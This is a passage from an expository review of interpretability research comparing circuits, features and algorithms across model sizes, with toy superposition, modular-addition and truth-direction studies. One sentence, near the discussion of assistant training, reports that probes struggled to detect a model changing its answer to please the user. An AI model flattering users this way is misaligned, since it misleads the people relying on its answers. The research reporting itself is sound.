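As with SAE latents, comparisons across sizes need a baseline for how much circuits differ when the model stays the same. Rai and colleagues measured this with 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One variant of IOI, for example, replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For each variant, they took the top 5% of edges as the circuit, then measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index.

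| Circuits compared | Overlap | Shared edges if each circuit had 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the data for one variant | 0.58 | 73 |
| Two variants of one task (range of averages) | 0.30 to 0.66 | 46 to 80 |
| Two random sets of edges | 0.026 | 5 |

At the top of the range, two variants had circuits at least as similar as those from two halves of the same data. At the bottom, more than half of the edges changed even though the model and task stayed the same. A comparison of two model sizes should therefore use the same prompts for both and include a repeat on fresh examples. It should also use the same method for both sizes. Li and Subramani found that circuits from two methods had an overlap of 0.23 for the same task and model, while circuits from one method had an overlap of 0.56 across different tasks.

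Overlap is also a poor predictor of whether a circuit still works on another variant's prompts. Rai and colleagues tested each circuit on the prompts of the other variant in its pair, and counted a failure if it was less faithful than that variant's own circuit by more than sampling error would explain. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred only one way.

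A highly faithful circuit can still contain more than one mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on a task of remembering which object was in which box, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. When the researchers mixed the two datasets, they found one circuit of the same size that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Someone who didn't know the datasets had been mixed could mistake this circuit for a single algorithm. Similarly, if a larger model used an extra mechanism for some IOI sentences, researchers who found a single faithful circuit in it could miss how it differed from a smaller model.

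Models can be compared by how their circuits transfer between variants of a task, without matching components across models. In GPT-2 small and both larger models, circuits for IOI with names and IOI with letters did not transfer in either direction, while circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred both ways between every pair of variants. The three models therefore divide some tasks in the same way, although the largest has more than 60 times as many parameters as the smallest. The match is incomplete, because circuits for two other IOI variants failed in both directions only in Llama.

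### Algorithms, components and features

Two models use the same algorithm if they go through the same intermediate steps. They use the same components if corresponding heads and MLPs carry out those steps, and the same features if the steps pass on the same properties in corresponding directions. Pythia still carried out the name-moving step after losing the head that had performed it, so an algorithm can stay the same when its components change. Conversely, unrelated tasks in Li and Subramani's models shared most of their components, though they can hardly all use the same algorithm.

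In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) distinguishes the algorithm a model learns from the directions that represent it. He trained three one-layer transformers of the same size, with different seeds, to predict a sequence that moves at random between four states. In each model, three of the 64 dimensions were enough for the task, and removing them reduced accuracy to chance. These three-dimensional spaces were nearly perpendicular between models, with an overlap of 0.02 to 0.04, so comparing directions alone would have suggested that the models had nothing in common. But after a linear change of coordinates, the contents of the spaces had a correlation of about 0.99.

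Schiffman then studied IOI in six language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen 2.5 32B. He looked for small subspaces, or "cores", at the repeated name and the last token. The two cores together had 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model. When he kept only the cores, the models still separated the right name from the wrong one almost perfectly. When he removed both, performance fell to between 0.53 and 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

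In each model, a linear map described how information passes from the first core to the second. When Schiffman changed the first core, the model's own map predicted 77% of the resulting change in the second, on average. A map from another model predicted 60% after he aligned the two models' activations, and 0% when he shuffled the alignment. This is good evidence that the models share a step in the computation. The models include GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the pair for which Shao and colleagues' method could not predict the important components of the IOI circuit. But the 60% is an average over models that differ in family as well as size, so it does not show how much predictive accuracy is lost as models grow.

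Reliably reversing the answer required changing the first core along two directions, one common to all pairs of names and the other given by the difference between the two names in the sentence. This fits the finding in Pythia that name movers use both the position and the identity of the repeated name.

For a simpler task, a single feature carried over. In each of the six models, Schiffman found one direction that controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. The positions of the same sentences along these directions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between the three sizes of GPT-2, and at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. However, grammatical number is an unusually easy case because it has only two values, which one direction can represent.

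## Networks that reorganise as they grow

Researchers could not tell from only three Qwen 2.5 models why the models' factual recall came to depend on a different layer. Causes are easier to find in toy networks and controlled training runs, where researchers can change one thing at a time and measure the effect on the representation.

### Five features in two dimensions, then in five

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths x into fewer numbers h, then recover the list:

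h = Wx and x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. A feature is absent with some fixed probability and otherwise has a strength between 0 and 1.

With five features and two dimensions, the best arrangement depends on how often features are absent. If they are always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and leaves out the other three. If each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. Features that share space can interfere with one another, but rare features seldom occur together, so this causes fewer errors. When only one feature is active, ReLU also removes any negative interference with the others.

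The table shows how five sparse, equally important features can be arranged as the number of dimensions grows. The last column uses Elhage and colleagues' measure of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself.

| Dimensions | Arrangement | Cosine similarity between two features | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pentagon | 0.31 or −0.81 | 2/5 |
| 3 | Triangle, with an opposite pair perpendicular to it | −0.5, −1 or 0 | 2/3 or 1/2 |
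| 5 | Five perpendicular directions | 0 | 1 |

Elhage and colleagues observed the pentagon directly and the three-dimensional arrangement as part of a larger network. They did not train a network for the five-dimensional case, but it follows from the equations that with perpendicular directions of length 1 and b = 0, the output equals the input and the error is zero.

The five-dimensional network keeps all the information in the two-dimensional one, since multiplying the five strengths by the smaller network's W gives the two-dimensional activation. The five strengths can't always be recovered from that activation, because different combinations of features can produce the same one. If we number the pentagon's corners in order, features 1 and 3 together at full strength produce the same activation as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62.

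Both networks represent the same five features, so the set of features is also nested, but the features' directions are arranged differently. In the pentagon, some features are closer together than others, whereas in five dimensions they are all equally far apart. RSA compares how distances rank, so it would find no agreement. The low RSA scores between the two Gemma 2 models could arise in the same way, even if the models shared many features.

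A direction from the smaller network also transfers poorly. If the features are independent and equally frequent, the best linear map turns the smaller network's direction for feature 1 into

(0.40, 0.12, −0.32, −0.32, 0.12)

Adding this vector in the larger network strengthens feature 1 but also changes the other four. The vector's cosine similarity with the larger network's direction for feature 1 is 0.63, below the threshold of 0.7 that several SAE studies use to count a match. A researcher using that threshold could wrongly conclude that the larger network lacks the feature.

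This example may exaggerate how much real models change with size, because its larger network has room for every feature. Elhage and colleagues found that when features far outnumber dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features stored. Each feature then has about as much space as before, so the local shapes could stay the same, though a feature might share its space with different neighbours.

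The arrangement can also change abruptly while the network stays the same size, much as an optimal bottleneck code suddenly gains a symbol. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in the pentagon rarer, the shape first deformed smoothly. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so two networks of the same size could differ in shape by chance, and they had to train each network several times and keep the best result.

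If two features always occur together and the network has room for only one, it stores their sum and loses the difference between them. A network with room for both can store them separately. This split loses no information, because adding the two strengths gives the combined feature.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their toy model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) partly explains it, starting from the observation that trained toy networks use nearly all their capacity. If they use all of it, the features must divide into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, and each group must be spread evenly over its subspace, like the directions from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. This accounts for the regular shapes in the toy model, but it does not establish that language models have them.

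### Two ways to add on a clock

The toy networks in the last example all do the same thing with different accuracy, but networks trained on modular addition can be equally accurate and still work differently. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms, both of which start by placing the numbers around a circle. With a modulus of 12, each number *a* sits at an angle of 30*a* degrees.

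The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°, which add up to 390°, or 30° after a full turn. That is the position of 1. Computing the new point requires multiplication, since

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Attention can supply the multiplication.

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15°, and doubling this angle gives 30°. The network can approximate the doubling with ReLUs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

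| Sum | Answer | Clock's point | Pizza's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 30°, at distance 1 from the centre | 15°, at distance 0.97 |
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 30°, at distance 1 | 195°, at distance 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 30°, at distance 1 | 15°, at distance 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 240°, at distance 1 | The centre |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 300°, at distance 1 | The centre |

The last two rows show the Pizza's weakness. If two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle to double. The score for a possible answer c reflects this:

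- Clock: cos(30° × (a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but nearly opposite pairs still get low scores. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

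Zhong and colleagues varied the width of networks and the strength of their attention, from a fixed, uniform pattern to ordinary learned attention. Networks tended to learn the Pizza when attention was weak and the Clock when it was strong. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock, so a wider network with the same attention setting could learn the Pizza instead. The researchers suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. These results cover only the networks that arranged the numbers in circles, about a third of the successful one-layer networks.

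### Can one algorithm's variables give the other's?

Doubling the angle of the Pizza's midpoint and moving it out to the circle gives the Clock's point, for every pair of inputs when the modulus is odd. The reverse isn't possible, because different midpoints can share a Clock point, as those for 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 do modulo 12. With a modulus of 59, the Clock's point contains 5.9 bits about the two inputs, just enough to give the answer, while the midpoint contains 10.8 bits, which identify both numbers but not their order.

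If a network switches from Clock to Pizza as it widens, it therefore loses no information at this step, and its answers stay the same although its units change. However, the best linear map from the midpoint to the Clock's point explains none of the variance, because doubling an angle is not a linear operation. An affine map would therefore fail to transfer a probe. After the Pizza network has doubled the angle, a linear map explains about 81% of the variance.

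In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute whether the algorithms are distinct. They examined the inputs to the first layer of ReLU neurons, including those in networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For neurons tuned to the same circle, they found a disc of midpoints in the supposed Clock network as well as the Pizza network. In both, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

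They then trained 703 networks of each design and measured which inputs activated each neuron most. The difference between the two designs on this measure was small but statistically significant. The difference was large on one of Zhong and colleagues' original measures, which tests whether the output is equally sensitive to both inputs. So the networks share a geometry in their first layer but differ in other respects.

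The same study also includes a case of exact nesting. A network that receives the two numbers' positions side by side, without first adding them, learns four coordinates:

(cos A, sin A, cos B, sin B)

Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth gives twice the Pizza's midpoint, so a linear map can recover the midpoint from the four coordinates. No function can recover the coordinates from the midpoint, because the midpoint is the same whichever order the two numbers come in. This difference came from the network's design rather than its size.

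McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Each circle narrows down the possible answers, and the network outputs the one that best fits all the circles. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Whether two networks count as using the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

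McCracken and colleagues also found a case in which larger networks have fewer features. Networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number use every possible circle, which means 29 circles for a modulus of 59. Adding layers sharply reduces the number of circles, which then grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Learned input vectors have the same effect. When the modulus is prime, each circle distinguishes all the numbers, so dropping circles loses no information about the inputs. But a linear map can't turn one circle into another, so a search for the smaller network's circles in the larger one would mostly fail.

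Which circles a network uses depends partly on chance. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified setting, one circle comes to dominate each neuron during training, and the neuron's random starting weights determine which one. With 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, the network used all 11 possible circles. A network that wide would include the circles of any narrower one simply because it includes them all.

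A general language model may not use the small networks' method. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a single base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times. Its circles have periods such as 10 and 100, whereas a small network trained only to add months would need circles with a period of 12. Training is a more likely reason for this difference than size.

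### From surface features to truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction in the activations of three Llama 2 models that separates true statements from false ones. One test used comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and similar statements with "smaller". They plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation.

In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for the "larger" and "smaller" statements. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both.

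A feature for "the first number is larger" would explain the result for the 13B model:

| Statement | First number is larger | Contains "larger" | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 is larger than 52 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 52 is larger than 61 | No | Yes | No |
| 61 is smaller than 52 | Yes | No | No |
| 52 is smaller than 61 | No | No | Yes |

A probe trained on the first two rows could learn the first column instead of truth, and would then be wrong on the other two rows. But the first two columns together determine the third, just as units P and Q determined the animals' class even though no linear probe could read it from them. So a larger model that adds a direction for truth may only be making the same information easier to use.

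The plots don't rule out a truth direction in the smaller models, because it could lie among the directions with less variance. Marks and Tegmark also tested probes, which worked on a wider range of topics in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers added them to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and subtracted them for true ones. A score of 1 means the change made the model treat a false statement just like a true one, or the reverse.

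| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on statements about cities | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Difference between average true and false statements about cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Difference between likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row suggests that truth has much more influence in the larger model, but the second shows no such increase. The third row comes from text that isn't factual, so the effect of the second direction may reflect likelihood as well as truth. The evidence for a more general concept in larger models therefore comes mainly from the plots and probes, and it covers three models in one family. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) adds some support. Among its Gemma and Qwen models, which have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters,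 the smaller ones separated true and false statements less clearly.

Similar changes occur between layers of a single model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about cities in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds. They also found that truth became readable in much later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts. A researcher who compares one layer from each of two models could therefore mistake a difference in depth for an effect of size.

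*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B has some directions that work across many kinds of truth and others that work for only one, such as truth within fiction. Steering with the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering with a general one slightly worsened its performance. A larger model could therefore gain a general concept and still rely on narrower ones for its answers.

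Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. After this training, probes for factual truth were worse at detecting when a model changed its answer to please the user. Their scores fell from 0.74 to 0.62 for the 70B model and from 0.74 to 0.59 for the 8B model, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing a small base model with a large assistant would therefore mix the effect of this training with the effect of size.

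*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible reason for a truth direction to form. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, the truth of the text so far helps to predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

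### Features that turn during training

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features through training in Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that takes in activations from several versions of a model at once. Each latent has a single activation for each token but a separate direction for each version. If a latent's direction for one version has almost no length, that version lacks the feature.

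The researchers used 32 snapshots of each model, from its random starting weights to the end of training. Some features were present from the start and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, about when Trott found previous-token heads emerging in smaller Pythia models. Features that formed later tended to be more complex, though the correlation was moderate (0.31 in a sample of 100).

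In the 160-million-parameter model, most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots. Because 21 of the 32 snapshots come from step 1,000 or later, a typical feature lasted for most of the remaining training. But at around step 1,000, the directions of most features became nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones, and after that they turned more slowly. A probe or steering vector from before step 1,000 would therefore probably fail later in training, even if its feature still existed.

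The method favours finding features that persist, because a latent must have the same activation in every snapshot that uses it. A feature that gradually came to respond to different inputs could appear as one latent fading and another forming, which would make reorganisation look like ordinary loss and gain. The results also do not show how much of the information in an early snapshot remains in a later one.

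Training time is also an imperfect stand-in for model size. Each snapshot inherits its weights from the one before, so features may last because nothing pushes the model to change them, whereas a larger model starts from new random weights. The number of dimensions stays the same during training, so training lacks the change that turned the pentagon into five perpendicular directions. An early snapshot is also unfinished, whereas a fully trained small model has had time to learn complex features and arrange them to fit its limited space. Ge and colleagues studied models of two sizes but did not match features between them.

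### Training on broad or fine classes

*Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) compares networks that differ only in the number of classes they were trained on, with the same architecture and images. To create broad classes, Mehta and Bonner took an existing network's representation of the images and split it in two at the median along the direction of greatest variation. Splitting along the second direction as well gave four classes, and a third split gave eight, with each new split subdividing the existing classes. They then trained new networks on 2 to 64 of these classes and compared them with networks trained on the usual 1,000 categories.

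The geometry is clearest with four classes. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the classes overlapped in the network trained on 1,000 categories but formed separate arcs of a ring in the network trained on four. The first network still contained information about the four classes, because Mehta and Bonner had derived them from its representation, but it did not organise the images mainly by class.

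The similarity structure of networks trained on only eight broad classes resembled brain activity in humans and macaques at least as closely as that of networks trained on 1,000 categories. It resembled human judgments of similarity much more closely. The researchers reduced both kinds of network to their leading dimensions to test whether training on broad classes merely removes the finer ones. If that were the only difference, both kinds should then have resembled brain activity equally closely, but they did not.

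The networks here were deliberately trained to sort images differently, so the experiment shows the effect of changing the target, not of adding parameters. The 1,000 categories also do not subdivide the eight classes, because two photographs from one category can fall on opposite sides of a median. However, Mehta and Bonner found similar trends when they used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, to group the categories into broad classes.

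Learning finer distinctions can rearrange the whole representation in these vision networks, even when the broad classes remain readable. In Nava and Wyart's linear word embeddings, by contrast, finer distinctions leave the coordinates for broad ones unchanged.
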